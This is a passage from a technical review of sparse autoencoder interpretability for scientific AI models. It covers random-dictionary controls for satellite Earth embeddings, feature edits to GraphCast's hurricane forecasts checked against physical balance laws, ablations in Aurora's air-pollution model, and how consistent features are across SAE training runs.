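The random dictionary scores about as well as the trained ones on the number of groups each feature matches. It has 234 features that match at least one group, compared with 136 for Matryoshka. About 54% of the 234 match exactly one group, compared with about 40% of the 136, so the trained features that match aren't purer. The random dictionary's features also vary over distances similar to those of the trained features, with a typical correlation length of 23 km.

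Random directions can match kinds of land because similar land has similar embeddings, and the encoder tends to use a direction only for vectors that point roughly the same way. Each random direction therefore ends up with a set of similar pixels. Similarly, if pins were dropped at random on a map and every town were assigned to its nearest pins, the towns around each pin would have a lot in common.

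The trained dictionaries match more map classes, but this is weak evidence that training helps. Each count comes from a single run. The ReLU SAE matched only 111 classes, fewer than the random dictionary, and the raw numbers matched 151.

Training makes a large difference on only one measure, reconstruction. On AlphaEarth, BatchTopK leaves about an eighth as much variance unexplained as the random dictionary does. On Tessera, it leaves 8% unexplained, compared with 47% for the random dictionary. Trained dictionaries also reconstruct three other embeddings better than random ones do. Training therefore finds directions that describe the embeddings efficiently.

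Good reconstruction is weak evidence that those directions are meaningful. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial vectors of 100 numbers, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU, recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The satellite SAEs explain far more variance, so these recovery rates may not apply to them, but rare kinds of land are the most likely to be missing from their dictionaries.

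### Why sparse features match so few concepts

The low number of matches is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a feature is either on or off, and is active on a share p of the pixels in a class and a share q of those outside it. To calculate AUROC, we compare a random pixel from inside the class with one from outside. The inside pixel wins if the feature is active only there, which has a probability of p(1 − q). If the feature is active on both pixels or neither, the result is a tie, which counts as half a win:

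AUROC = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + ½(p − q)

Reaching 0.65 requires p − q to be at least 0.3, so the feature must be active on at least 30% of the class, even if it is never active anywhere else. Real features activate with varying strength, which can break ties between two active pixels, but this doesn't lower the 30% minimum.

With 16 of 1,024 features active on each pixel, the average feature is active on only 1.6% of pixels. If forest covers 30% of the land and an average feature is active only in forest, it is active on about 5% of forest pixels and its AUROC is 0.53. It then counts as matching no class, even though it is never active outside forest. An average feature can match a class only if the class covers at most about 5% of the land.

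A raw number, by contrast, has a value on every pixel, so it can rank them all and match many groups at once. So the difference between 12 matches and none reflects how often each is active more than how clear its meaning is.

A feature can be active much more often than average. The corn feature that Young and Keshav found is active on 81% of the corn in their Iowa test area and about 7% of the other pixels, so the formula gives an AUROC of 0.87. Sparsity doesn't prevent a feature from matching a common class, but few features in a global dictionary are active often enough to do so.

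Precision would be more informative than AUROC for the features that match nothing. The hypothetical forest feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.05, which shows that it is active only on forest pixels and covers only one part of the world's forests. A feature active on random pixels would have a similar AUROC but a precision of only 0.3.

### Features that mark a region

Some Earth embeddings come from location encoders, which receive only a latitude and longitude. Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026), in *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on three of these encoders. Among the features they highlight, one marks rainforest in the Amazon basin and another marks deserts in Australia. A third responds to both farmland and desert around the Middle East and the Horn of Africa, so it may represent a region more than a type of land. Some features respond to image faults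 around Greenland, which could help maintainers of the training data.

Young and Keshav point out that features of a location encoder can describe only where a place is, not what happened there. The encoder gives a forest the same vector before and after a fire.

To measure whether a feature has a single meaning, Betti and colleagues score how similar the places are on which it is active:

score = Σ aᵢaₖsᵢₖ / Σ aᵢaₖ

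The sums run over all pairs of places i and k. Here aᵢ and aₖ are the feature's strengths at the two places, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and sᵢₖ is the similarity of the places. One version of the score measures similarity by comparing their satellite images or photographs, and the other by how close together they are. The geographic version can penalise a good feature. For example, a feature for rainforest in the Amazon, the Congo and Borneo would score lower than one that marked only a small part of the Amazon.

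Benson and colleagues calculated both scores for their own SAEs. On AlphaEarth, a feature equally active everywhere would have an image score of 0.262. The random dictionary averaged 0.437 and the trained dictionaries 0.463 to 0.472, so sparsity alone accounts for over 80% of the gain over that baseline. For the geographic score, sparsity accounts for 69% to 81% of the gain. Training makes more difference on Tessera, where the random dictionary achieves about two-thirds of the gain in image score and 50% to 63% of the gain in geographic score.

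### Random dictionaries and random host models

There are two ways to put randomness into a control, and they answer different questions.

| Control | Host model | Dictionary | If the scores barely change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Trained | Random | They don't depend on the directions the SAE learned |
| Untrained host model | Random | Trained | They don't depend on what the host model learned |

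Korznikov and colleagues compared frozen baselines with trained SAEs on language models. For feature interpretability, the baselines scored 0.87 and the trained SAEs 0.90. For detecting concepts with a few features, the baselines scored 0.69 and the SAEs 0.72. For making targeted changes to what a model recalls, the baselines scored 0.73 and the SAEs 0.72.

However, the baseline that matched trained SAEs on these targeted changes was not fully random. It let each direction move during training as long as its cosine with its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. With the dictionary fully frozen, the score was only 0.57 to 0.62. A cosine of 0.8 leaves a lot of room, because a direction can take the form

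w = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random start and u is any direction perpendicular to it. The SAE can therefore learn a direction with a cosine of 0.6 to almost any target. In the 2,304 dimensions of one of the models they tested, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The dictionary for AlphaEarth and Tessera was completely frozen, which makes it a cleaner control.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead randomised the weights of the host models, which were language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained a new SAE on each. They scored the features using descriptions from another language model. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and differed more for smaller models.

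Much of this probably comes from the words themselves. A random network still gives the same word a similar vector each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word. When the researchers replaced each word's vector with new random noise each time the word occurred, the scores fell almost to chance. In the trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random models still responded to only one or a few.

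An untrained GraphCast also receives real weather. Its random weights scramble temperature, wind and location, but the node vectors still depend on these inputs, so its features also had daily and yearly cycles. MacMillan and Ouellette compared the 20 most active features from the trained and untrained versions only by eye, and they report no cyclone score for the untrained version. If one of its features also had an F1 near 0.48, the cyclone feature would be evidence of how distinctive cyclones are in the input, but little evidence of what GraphCast learned.

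Simon and Zou's labelled comparison gave a clearer result, since their shuffled ESM-2 produced features for single amino acids but none for Swiss-Prot concepts. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found much more structure in trained chess models than in random ones. An untrained model may be enough to produce features for concepts already visible in the input, such as a word or an amino acid. Recognizing a binding site requires context, so a feature for one is better evidence that the host model learned something.

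Neither of the two studies of AlphaEarth and Tessera trained an SAE on an untrained satellite model. The closest test is in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Mapping Ecosystem Functioning* (Benson, Jung and colleagues, 2026), which trained a Matryoshka SAE directly on the seasonal cycles in satellite and climate data. That SAE's features were also active only over particular regions, so regional features can come from the data and the sparsity limit without a satellite model.

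### Three kinds of woodland

A dictionary might still help ecologists by splitting a broad class into useful types. Benson and colleagues picked three Matryoshka features that are active mainly on woody vegetation and, from about 100,000 patches, looked at the 2,000 where each was strongest. For one feature, 80% of these patches were in a tropical rainforest climate, and for another, 91% were in subarctic or cool continental climates. The third was strongest in dry savanna and shrubland.

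The random dictionary has such features too. Its best features for these three climates have 98% to 99% of their strongest patches in the right zones, compared with 93% to 96% for the best trained features. But the trained features look better on a map. The random dictionary's savanna feature covers the Sahel but misses southern Africa, South America and Australia, and its tropical feature misses the Congo basin. The random features are also active on almost every pixel of their strongest patches, while the trained ones vary within a patch. This is some evidence that training helps, but it depends on visual judgement.

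In a separate test, the researchers assigned every forest patch to one of up to six features and compared the resulting groups with random, geographically compact groups of the same sizes. The features' groups did not match maps of biomes or natural vegetation significantly better than the random groups did (p = 0.31 and 0.14). Because climate varies gradually from place to place, almost any compact division of the world's forests will roughly follow it. Determining whether the features separate types of woodland or just regions would require field data.

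### Warning about unfamiliar land

Another hope is that separate features for forest and cropland would reveal when a mapping model is being applied to land unlike its training data. Benson and colleagues trained linear models to predict canopy height or elevation from the raw embeddings, then tested them in distant places or different climates. For each test pixel, they measured the distance to the five most similar training pixels, giving more weight to dimensions that mattered more for the prediction. If this distance is a good warning, it should be larger where the model's error is larger.

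They measured this with a rank correlation and compared distances in the raw embedding with distances based on 16 active features. They also tried an untrained sparse code, which keeps each pixel's 16 strongest matches among 1,024 random directions. The table shows the median gain in correlation over the raw embedding and how many of the 88 tests had a gain.

| Target and code | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
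|---|---|---|
| Canopy height, trained SAE | +0.17 (77) | +0.21 (75) |
| Canopy height, random code | +0.19 (75) | +0.07 (57) |
| Elevation, trained SAE | 0.00 (41) | +0.02 (49) |

For canopy height on AlphaEarth, random directions work as well as learned ones. On Tessera, the trained SAE gains about three times as much as random directions do, the best evidence in these tests that a learned dictionary can be useful. The 88 tests are not fully independent, because they reuse the same 16 groups of test pixels with different training data.

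The researchers suggest that canopy height depends on the type of vegetation, which a few features can identify, while elevation varies within every type. They didn't test the original idea, that unfamiliar land is hard to detect because some raw numbers have two meanings. Testing it would require excluding one type of land from the training data while keeping another type that shares a raw number with it.

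The SAE's warnings also can't simply replace those from the raw embedding. When the researchers left Europe out of the training data for canopy height, the SAE flagged 526 of 6,910 European pixels that the raw embedding treated as familiar, and it didn't flag 271 that the raw embedding did.

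## Does changing a feature change the forecast as physics would?

GraphCast's most closely studied SAE uses activations from layer 8, and the model runs eight more layers and a decoder after that. A researcher can therefore change a feature at layer 8, let the model finish, and see what happens to the forecast. An Earth embedding is the last thing its model computes, so researchers can only check what its features correspond to.

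A feature can match storms without the forecast depending on it. Suppose a layer stores a storm's strength twice, along directions A and B, and the later layers use only B. A feature along A would match every storm, yet removing it would not change the forecast. Liu and colleagues show that GraphCast's features correspond to cyclones, but they point out that this doesn't show the forecast relies on those features. Only changing or removing the features could show that.

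Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared the two kinds of evidence in four language models. Given the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", one model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the top feature in a statistical ranking barely changed this probability, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example for its contrast, but the overall results agree with it. Among ablations that had any effect, a linear probe predicted the direction of the change correctly in only 17% to 35% of cases, depending on the model, with predictions of no change counted as wrong. The model's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation, was right in 91% to 97%.

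### Editing one feature

To change feature j, MacMillan and Ouellette run GraphCast up to layer 8 and encode each node's activation vector x. This gives the strengths z and the reconstruction x̂ = Dz + b, which misses part of x. They multiply the strength of feature j by 1 + γ to get a new list z′, decode it, and add the missing part back:

x′ = Dz′ + b + (x − x̂)

All the other features cancel out, which leaves

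x′ = x + γzⱼwⱼ

where wⱼ is the direction of feature j. A γ of 0.1 makes the feature 10% stronger, and a γ of −1 removes it.

Without the reconstruction error added back, GraphCast would continue from the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x, and the forecast would change even with γ = 0. Reconstruction errors can make a model's output much worse, as they did in GPT-4. With the error added back, γ = 0 gives GraphCast's ordinary forecast, so any difference must come from the edit.

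Scaling a feature has no effect where the feature is inactive, because zⱼ is zero there, so it can strengthen a storm that GraphCast already represents but can't create one in calm air. And if the SAE has captured only part of GraphCast's representation of a storm, the rest stays in the error term and ablating the feature doesn't remove it. A weak effect is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

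### Hurricane Ida

MacMillan and Ouellette edited feature 3243, the best match for catalogued cyclones. They ran seven ten-day forecasts from 28 August 2021, when Hurricane Ida was beginning to intensify rapidly. In each forecast, they scaled the feature to a different percentage of its natural strength (50%, 90%, 95%, 100%, 105%, 110% or 150%) at all 40 steps.

The stronger the feature, the higher the storm's maximum wind and the lower its minimum pressure. At 150%, the storm intensified to a physically impossible strength. In the other six forecasts, it kept roughly the same path and died out over land. The other cyclones tested responded similarly.

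The runaway storm probably comes from feedback. Each forecast becomes the input for the next step, so a stronger storm is likely to raise the feature's natural strength, which the edit then multiplies by 1.5 again. A change of 5% or 10% also builds up, but slowly enough that the storm reaches land before it runs away.

The ordered response is good evidence that the forecast depends on this direction in GraphCast's activations. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents a hurricane, since a direction that represented only fast wind would also produce stronger winds. MacMillan and Ouellette therefore checked the edited forecasts against three physical laws.

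One is hydrostatic balance, between gravity and the vertical pressure difference. It ties the average temperature T of a layer of air to the layer's thickness:

T = g(Z₂ − Z₁) / (R ln(p₁/p₂))

Here Z₁ and Z₂ are the heights at which the pressure is p₁ and p₂, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and R is the gas constant for dry air. T includes a small adjustment for moisture. Between 1,000 and 500 hectopascals (hPa), warming the layer by one degree makes it about 20 metres thicker.

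Another is conservation of mass:

∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y + ∂ω/∂p = 0

Air that flows into a region from the sides has to leave by rising or sinking. GraphCast predicts both the horizontal winds, u and v, and the vertical motion, ω.

Both laws largely held except under the most extreme edits, though neither can hold exactly. Even ERA5 departs from hydrostatic balance by around 0.1 °C at 500 hPa because observations shift it away from its physical model. Rapidly rising air near a hurricane also breaks the balance in the real atmosphere.

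The most specific check was gradient wind balance, which applies to air circling a storm:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

The left-hand side is the inward push from the pressure difference at a distance r from the eye. The right-hand side contains the outward centrifugal force and the effect of the Earth's rotation, where v is now the speed of the circling wind and f depends on latitude. For a wind of 40 metres per second, 50 km from the eye at Ida's latitude, a 10% increase in speed requires a pressure slope about 20% steeper, so a feature that changed only the wind would fail this check.

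MacMillan and Ouellette calculated the wind that each storm's pressure field should produce and compared it with the forecast wind. The two matched well for moderate edits, so pressure and wind had changed together in the right proportion.

### Whether later layers restore the balance

MacMillan and Ouellette themselves object that the later layers may have produced this balance. GraphCast learned from weather in which wind and pressure nearly always balance, so it might turn any disturbance into a balanced storm.

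In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) measured how balance develops inside GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. For each layer, they trained a simple function that converts the layer's activation vectors into the form the decoder expects, so that the decoder can produce a weather map from an unfinished forecast. They then split the wind into a part for which the pressure gradient and the effect of the Earth's rotation balance, and a remainder.

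For patterns larger than about 1,000 km, GraphCast's remainder was at most a fifth as strong as the balanced part, even in the earliest layers. For smaller patterns, this ratio fell by about 30% across the processor's layers. A hurricane's core is one of these smaller patterns, so the objection is plausible for Ida. But Beylich and colleagues studied ordinary forecasts, not edited ones. They also trained their maps to match the final layer, so the maps themselves may have added some of the balance.

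GraphCast can't repair everything. In *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026) ran four AI weather models freely for 30 days, by which time the forecasts no longer resembled the real weather. They then ran the models for another 30 days, replacing the temperatures every six hours with the true values from a reanalysis. In a physical simulation, correct temperatures gradually pull the pressure and wind towards their true values, because the balance laws link all three.

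In Aurora, the error in the height of the 500 hPa level fell by 66% to 82%, depending on latitude. In GraphCast, it rose by 162% at 14°N and by 35% at 60°N, and fell by 5% at 40°N. GraphCast's east–west wind forecast improved by about 15% at 40°N and 60°N but got worse near the equator. The GraphCast results are for true temperatures at only 26 of its 37 levels. With true temperatures at all 37, the forecast broke down, and the wind near the South Pole reached almost 1,900 metres per second.

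This rules out the strong form of the objection, that GraphCast restores balance after any change, but GraphCast might still do so after a small edit to one feature. Diggikar and colleagues changed the whole globe, far beyond the ten days that GraphCast normally forecasts. They also measured the distance from the true weather, and a perfectly balanced forecast can still be wrong.

Earlier tests of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, gave mixed results. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023), researchers disturbed small areas and found that wind and pressure adjusted to each other within hours, much as they do in the real atmosphere. They had expected each disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevents that. But *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) reports that Pangu-Weather's wind and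 pressure fields become less consistent with each other as the forecast goes on.

A model that restores balance after a disturbance has learned some physics, because the real atmosphere does the same. It is not yet known whether the cyclone feature contributes to restoring that balance. One could test this directly by pushing the same nodes equally far in a random direction and repeating the gradient wind check. If the resulting storms were just as well balanced, the check would provide no evidence about the feature. MacMillan and Ouellette leave the question to future work.

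### Convection and spin in seven storms

Gu and Last did use controls, although they measured storm strength and not balance. GraphCast tends to forecast too little deepening, the fall in central pressure as a storm intensifies. They edited the features they had labelled as convection (2401) and low-level vorticity (3316) in 96-hour forecasts of seven rapidly intensifying storms. Their edit changes only the part of a feature's strength that exceeds its normal level:

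z′ = z + (α − 1) × max(z − z_normal, 0)

Here z_normal is the feature's typical strength at the same place and time of year without a storm. If the normal strength is 2 and the current strength is 5, α = 0 brings it down to 2, α = 1 leaves it at 5, and α = 2 raises it to 8. They applied this adjustment at every step, within 1,500 km of the storm's starting position.

Setting α = 0 for the convection feature reduced deepening by a median of 2.5 hPa, and doing so for the vorticity feature reduced it by 3.0 hPa. The reduction was less than 0.1 hPa for control features that are active equally often over the whole globe. This shows that the effect is specific to certain features, but the comparison is a weak test because the control features had only about 2% of the convection features' activity inside the storms, which left almost nothing to remove.

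Editing the storm's nodes in random directions by the same amount is a stricter control, because it disturbs them just as much. Gu and Last ran this control only for the convection features, and their headline comparison doesn't include it. It would also be useful to edit features that are strongly active in storms but unrelated to intensification.

Strengthening the features can also make the forecast more accurate. Gu and Last measured the error in each storm's minimum pressure against ERA5 while the storm was intensifying, and tried values of α up to 3. At the best value for each storm, strengthening the convection feature reduced the error by a median of 51%, and strengthening the vorticity feature reduced it by 42%.

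These figures depend on hindsight, because a forecaster can't know the best strength before the storm has happened. And since α = 1 leaves the forecast unedited, the best result from a search that includes it can never be worse than the original forecast. The best strength varied widely between storms. Tripling the excess convection cut the error by 75% for Hurricane Michael but more than tripled it for Typhoon Haishen.

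### Choosing the strength in advance

A fairer test chooses the strength for each storm using only the other six. Gu and Last compared the results of this test with bias correction, a standard way to adjust forecasts that requires no knowledge of GraphCast's internals. For each time step, they averaged the difference between ERA5 and the forecast pressure in the other six storms, then added that average to the forecast.

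| Error in minimum pressure (hPa) | No change | Convection, best strength in hindsight | Convection, strength from other storms | Vorticity, strength from other storms | Bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 8.87 | 2.59 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 3.96 |
| Michael | 6.40 | 1.62 | 5.72 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| Haishen | 4.87 | 2.37 | 12.88 | 3.90 | 2.70 |
| Goni | 4.71 | 1.98 | 3.73 | 2.40 | 1.05 |
| Haiyan | 1.81 | 1.23 | 7.54 | 1.47 | 1.98 |
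| Patricia | 6.56 | 6.44 | 6.50 | 3.81 | 2.28 |
| Wilma | 11.37 | 8.94 | 9.69 | 6.74 | 7.25 |
| Median | 6.40 | 2.37 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 2.28 |

Changing the convection feature now gives a median error of 7.43 hPa, worse than the 6.40 hPa from leaving it unchanged. The change still improved the forecasts for five of the seven storms, but it made Haishen and Haiyan far too deep. A forecaster would have no way of knowing in advance whether it would help or hurt.

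The vorticity feature does much better. It reduced the error in every storm, and its median of 2.54 hPa is close to the 2.28 hPa of bias correction. The best strength was always 3, the highest value tested, so a higher one might do better. Bias correction has an advantage in this comparison because it was fitted only to storms that intensified rapidly, and it would wrongly deepen an ordinary storm. The vorticity strength comes from the same storms, but the edit also depends on how active the feature is. An edit inside GraphCast also changes the storm's wind, rain and pressure together, while bias correction changes a single number.

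Gu and Last also doubled the excess activity of a group of three convection features in five Southern Hemisphere storms. The error fell by 70%, 38%, 30% and 5% in four storms and rose by 9% in the fifth. They didn't pick the best strength for each storm separately, but they also didn't compare the results with a bias correction.

In forecasts of Ida, doubling groups of convection or vorticity features also raised the activity of the cyclone feature, 3243, by up to 65%. An 85% rise would have matched its activity when GraphCast received the true weather at each step. The edits deepen the storm, and GraphCast receives the deeper storm as input at the next step. This is probably how they affect feature 3243, since all these features belong to the same layer. The result fits the idea that feature 3243 represents cyclone strength, but it isn't evidence of a direct connection between the features.

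Another experiment shows how little anyone understands these edits. Gu and Last calculated how layer 8 differs between a forecast that receives the true weather and one that runs freely. Adding the average difference from the other six storms reduced the error in five of seven cases. Adding each storm's own difference, which should be the better correction, reduced it in only four.

### When ERA5 is the yardstick

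All these errors are relative to ERA5, whose grid is too coarse to resolve the centre of an intense hurricane. For the seven storms, ERA5's minimum pressure was more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements. An edited forecast that matched ERA5 would therefore still be more than 40 hPa too weak, and the corrections in the table are only a few hPa.

This also makes it harder to judge when an edit has made a storm too deep. When editing the convection feature lowered Haishen's pressure below ERA5's, the error rose, but the forecast may have moved closer to the real pressure. That wouldn't make the edit right, since GraphCast has about the same resolution as ERA5 and shouldn't produce a pressure its grid can't represent. Gu and Last suggest scoring future edits against measurements of the storms themselves.

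Comparing an edited forecast with ERA5 is still a reasonable way to test whether the edit moves GraphCast towards what it was trained to predict, but it can't show whether the edit would have helped people in the hurricane's path.

### Features locked to the mesh

MacMillan and Ouellette discovered GraphCast's grid-locked features when they averaged each feature's activity over time and saw the pattern of the mesh.

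A feature can stay in one place for other reasons, so Gu and Last used a stricter definition. They shifted the weather in GraphCast's input east or west by five different angles, from 45 to 270 degrees. A weather feature should move with the weather, while a grid-locked one should stay on the same nodes. For each angle, they calculated

s = correlation with the old pattern in its old place − correlation with the old pattern shifted along with the weather

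and called a feature grid-locked if s was at least 0.5 for all five. Six features met this standard.

They then removed each feature throughout 48-hour forecasts from six dates in 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data. Removing one feature raised the global error in the height of the 500 hPa level by 1.5 metres, or 19%. Removing a land-related feature with similar coverage made almost no difference. Removing a vorticity feature also had little effect on the global error, although such features have a strong effect around a storm.

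A feature can therefore matter to the forecast without representing anything in the atmosphere. Anyone who looked only at features with weather labels would miss this one. Many other grid-locked features had much smaller effects, especially those active on few nodes.

Gu and Last suggest that grid-locked features might help carry information from one region to another. If they do, removing one should weaken the distant effects of strengthening a vorticity feature. In a first test, removing grid-locked feature 2954 made almost no difference to those effects.

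A simpler possibility is that a feature always active on the same nodes works like a constant that later layers depend on. Setting it to zero would then give those layers vectors unlike any from training, and the forecast would get worse even if the feature carried no information. One feature in the neutrino model PolarBERT seems to play a similar role. Replacing the grid-locked feature with its average strength at each node, instead of zero, would distinguish between the two explanations. If the error still rose, the feature's changes over time would have to matter.

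### Air pollution in Aurora

Physical checks are harder to apply when a model's ordinary forecasts already fail them. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of Microsoft's weather model Aurora that forecasts air pollution in 12-hour steps. The model contains no chemical equations, and its pollution training data came from analyses and reanalyses of past air quality by CAMS, the European atmosphere monitoring service. It is at least as accurate as the CAMS forecast on 76% of the quantities tested.

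Hu and colleagues trained 48 SAEs, one for each block in the main part of the model, and released them as AuroraScope, which has 475,136 features in total. The SAEs explain 99.7% of the variance in the outermost blocks but only about 78% in the middle. Hu and colleagues suspect that this is because each patch in the middle blocks can draw on every other patch, which makes its vector harder to describe. Each vector there also covers a larger area, so it may have more to represent.

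Some features follow the day-night boundary, or long plumes stretching from the continents over the oceans. Another is active almost entirely along a single line of latitude. Nothing in the atmosphere looks like that, so it is probably an artefact of the model's grid, much like GraphCast's grid-locked features.

To choose features for ablation, Hu and colleagues measured how much of a patch's activation vector x each feature accounts for:

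share = z² / ‖x − b‖²

They removed each of the ten features with the highest maximum share, one at a time, and describe two in detail. (Concentrations are in parts per billion, or ppb.)

| | Feature 2712 | Feature 2866 |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in surface ozone | 0.84 ppb | 0.82 ppb |
| Average change in nitrogen dioxide | 0.063 ppb | 0.037 ppb |

These averages ignore the direction of the change and hide much larger local effects. Removing feature 2712 raised ozone by as much as 24 ppb in one place and lowered it by 16 ppb in another. The forecast clearly depends on these features, as expected, because they were chosen for making up so much of a vector. Hu and colleagues don't compare them with random directions of the same size.

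Both ablations changed all the pollutants at once. This isn't necessarily a fault, because real pollutants affect one another. Nitric oxide, for example, destroys ozone and becomes nitrogen dioxide:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

If an ablation changed only the rate of this reaction, ozone and nitrogen dioxide would change by equal and opposite amounts. Instead, ozone changed 13 times as much as nitrogen dioxide for one feature and 22 times for the other. The maps don't look like chemistry either. For feature 2712, the change in ozone has sharp edges along coastlines and bands over the ocean that seem to follow the winds. Hu and colleagues also found that the largest patterns in Aurora's activations mostly reflect weather and geography, which the model had learned before it was trained on pollution.

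### Negative ozone

The features may be hard to interpret because Aurora's chemistry is itself inconsistent. Hu and colleagues tested the chemistry without the SAEs by adding nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide to the model's input at every location and height.

With 5 ppb of each gas, surface ozone fell in 89% of places after 12 hours, as the reaction above would suggest. The median concentration fell by 6.1 ppb. Through this reaction, 5 ppb of nitric oxide can remove at most 5 ppb of ozone, but other reactions can remove more, so a fall of that size is possible. However, ozone also fell below zero in some places, which can't happen in the real atmosphere because the reaction slows down as ozone runs out. Aurora seems to have learned that these gases lower ozone, but not that the concentration can't fall below zero.

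A smaller addition of 0.5 ppb raised ozone over parts of South America, central Africa and Southeast Asia. This could reflect real chemistry, since forests there release gases that help nitrogen oxides produce ozone. Aurora has no data on those gases, though, and may just have learned how ozone behaves in those regions.

Hu and colleagues also added 100 ppb of nitrogen oxides to a single column of air over Beijing. Within 12 hours, Aurora's forecast of nitrogen dioxide had changed over India, at least 2,000 km away. Polluted air would have had to travel there at more than 160 km per hour, against the usual westerly winds, and nitrogen dioxide normally stays near its source. Aurora also failed to preserve smoke that was already in its input. In its forecast for fires in north-western Spain in July 2022, the plume of carbon monoxide had largely blurred into the background after 24 hours, while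 in the CAMS forecast it drifted north for two days.

These failures limit what any ablation of Aurora can show. MacMillan and Ouellette could test an edited hurricane against the balance of wind and pressure because GraphCast's unedited hurricanes satisfy it. If removing a feature from Aurora produces an impossible mixture of gases, the feature may be meaningless, or it may represent a real process that the rest of the model handles badly. Hu and colleagues propose comparing features with independent records of how fast each gas forms and breaks down, which would test a feature's meaning without relying on Aurora's forecast.

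## Would a second sparse autoencoder find the same features?

Everything known about editing GraphCast's cyclone feature comes from one dictionary. An SAE starts training from random numbers generated from a seed, an arbitrary number the researcher picks. A feature that depended on the seed would be a poor candidate for a scientific variable, because physical quantities such as air temperature don't depend on a seed.

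### Why there is more than one answer

Training adjusts a dictionary in small steps, each meant to reduce the loss. It stops making progress when no small change helps, even if a very different dictionary would do as well or better. The loss can have several such stopping points, so the random start affects where training ends up. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, attribute the differences between dictionaries to this property of the loss.

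Some data also have several equally good dictionaries. In the colour example, rotating the red, green and blue directions by 60 degrees gives yellow, cyan and magenta, where yellow is the direction of an equal mix of red and green. One dictionary describes red with a single feature and yellow with two, and the other does the reverse. If single colours and equal mixes of two are equally common, both dictionaries give the same loss, so the random seed determines which one the autoencoder learns.

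SAEs with different dictionary sizes can also learn different features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine data made of circles, squares and triangles in three colours. A small SAE might learn six features, three for shapes and three for colours, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one can learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one at a time, which training for sparsity favours. The feature for squares has then split into three, each combining the shape with a colour. In an SAE trained on a weather model, features for "cyclone" and "western Pacific" could merge in the same way.

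### Counting shared features

Features are numbered arbitrarily, so researchers must pair them before comparing two dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They paired the encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

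Two SAEs for the small language model Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42% of their features, although both were trained on the same data in the same order. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features look meaningful. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal language, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1 at predicting its activity. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.27. A clear label therefore doesn't guarantee that another SAE would find the same feature.

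Leask and colleagues report a much higher figure, 94%, for SAEs of equal size on GPT-2. Their matching rule was looser, because it used only decoder directions and let several features share a partner. They also trained their SAEs with an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose found that such SAEs agree more than TopK SAEs.

SAEs of the same size can agree on their features and still miss others that a larger SAE finds. Leask and colleagues asked whether SAE features are canonical units, meaning unique, complete and indivisible. They compared an SAE of 1,536 features with one of 768 and found 657 features in the larger one that had no close match in the smaller, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding these to the smaller SAE cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so its dictionary had been incomplete.

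To test whether features are indivisible, an SAE was trained on the 49,152 directions in another SAE's dictionary. It represented a feature for Albert Einstein as a combination of simpler features, including ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. But across all the directions, the simpler features explained only 55% of the variance, so much of what a feature represents may not break down this way.

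### Scientific models and the amount of data

Some figures for scientific models are lower still. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), which studies a network trained on patients' records, reports that 21% of features recurred across three seeds and warns against treating single features as robust biomarkers. For the networks that solve physics equations, Patil and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.33 to 0.37 between matched features, with 1% to 2% of pairs above 0.7. Two random dictionaries of that size would average at most about 0.27. Patil and colleagues argue that the effects of removing a feature stay just as concentrated, but they measured this across retrained host models, not across SAEs.

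A shortage of data may explain part of this, since each of those physics SAEs had only 16,000 training vectors. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million vectors from a language model. Increasing the sample from 5 million to 50 million vectors raised the share of closely matching features from 2% to 29%, even though reconstruction was already good at 5 million. MacMillan and Ouellette's features may likewise have still been changing when their reconstruction error leveled off after 20 years of weather data.

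Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features as both amounts grow. The proof assumes that there is a single best dictionary and that training finds it. The colour example violates the first assumption, however much data is used.

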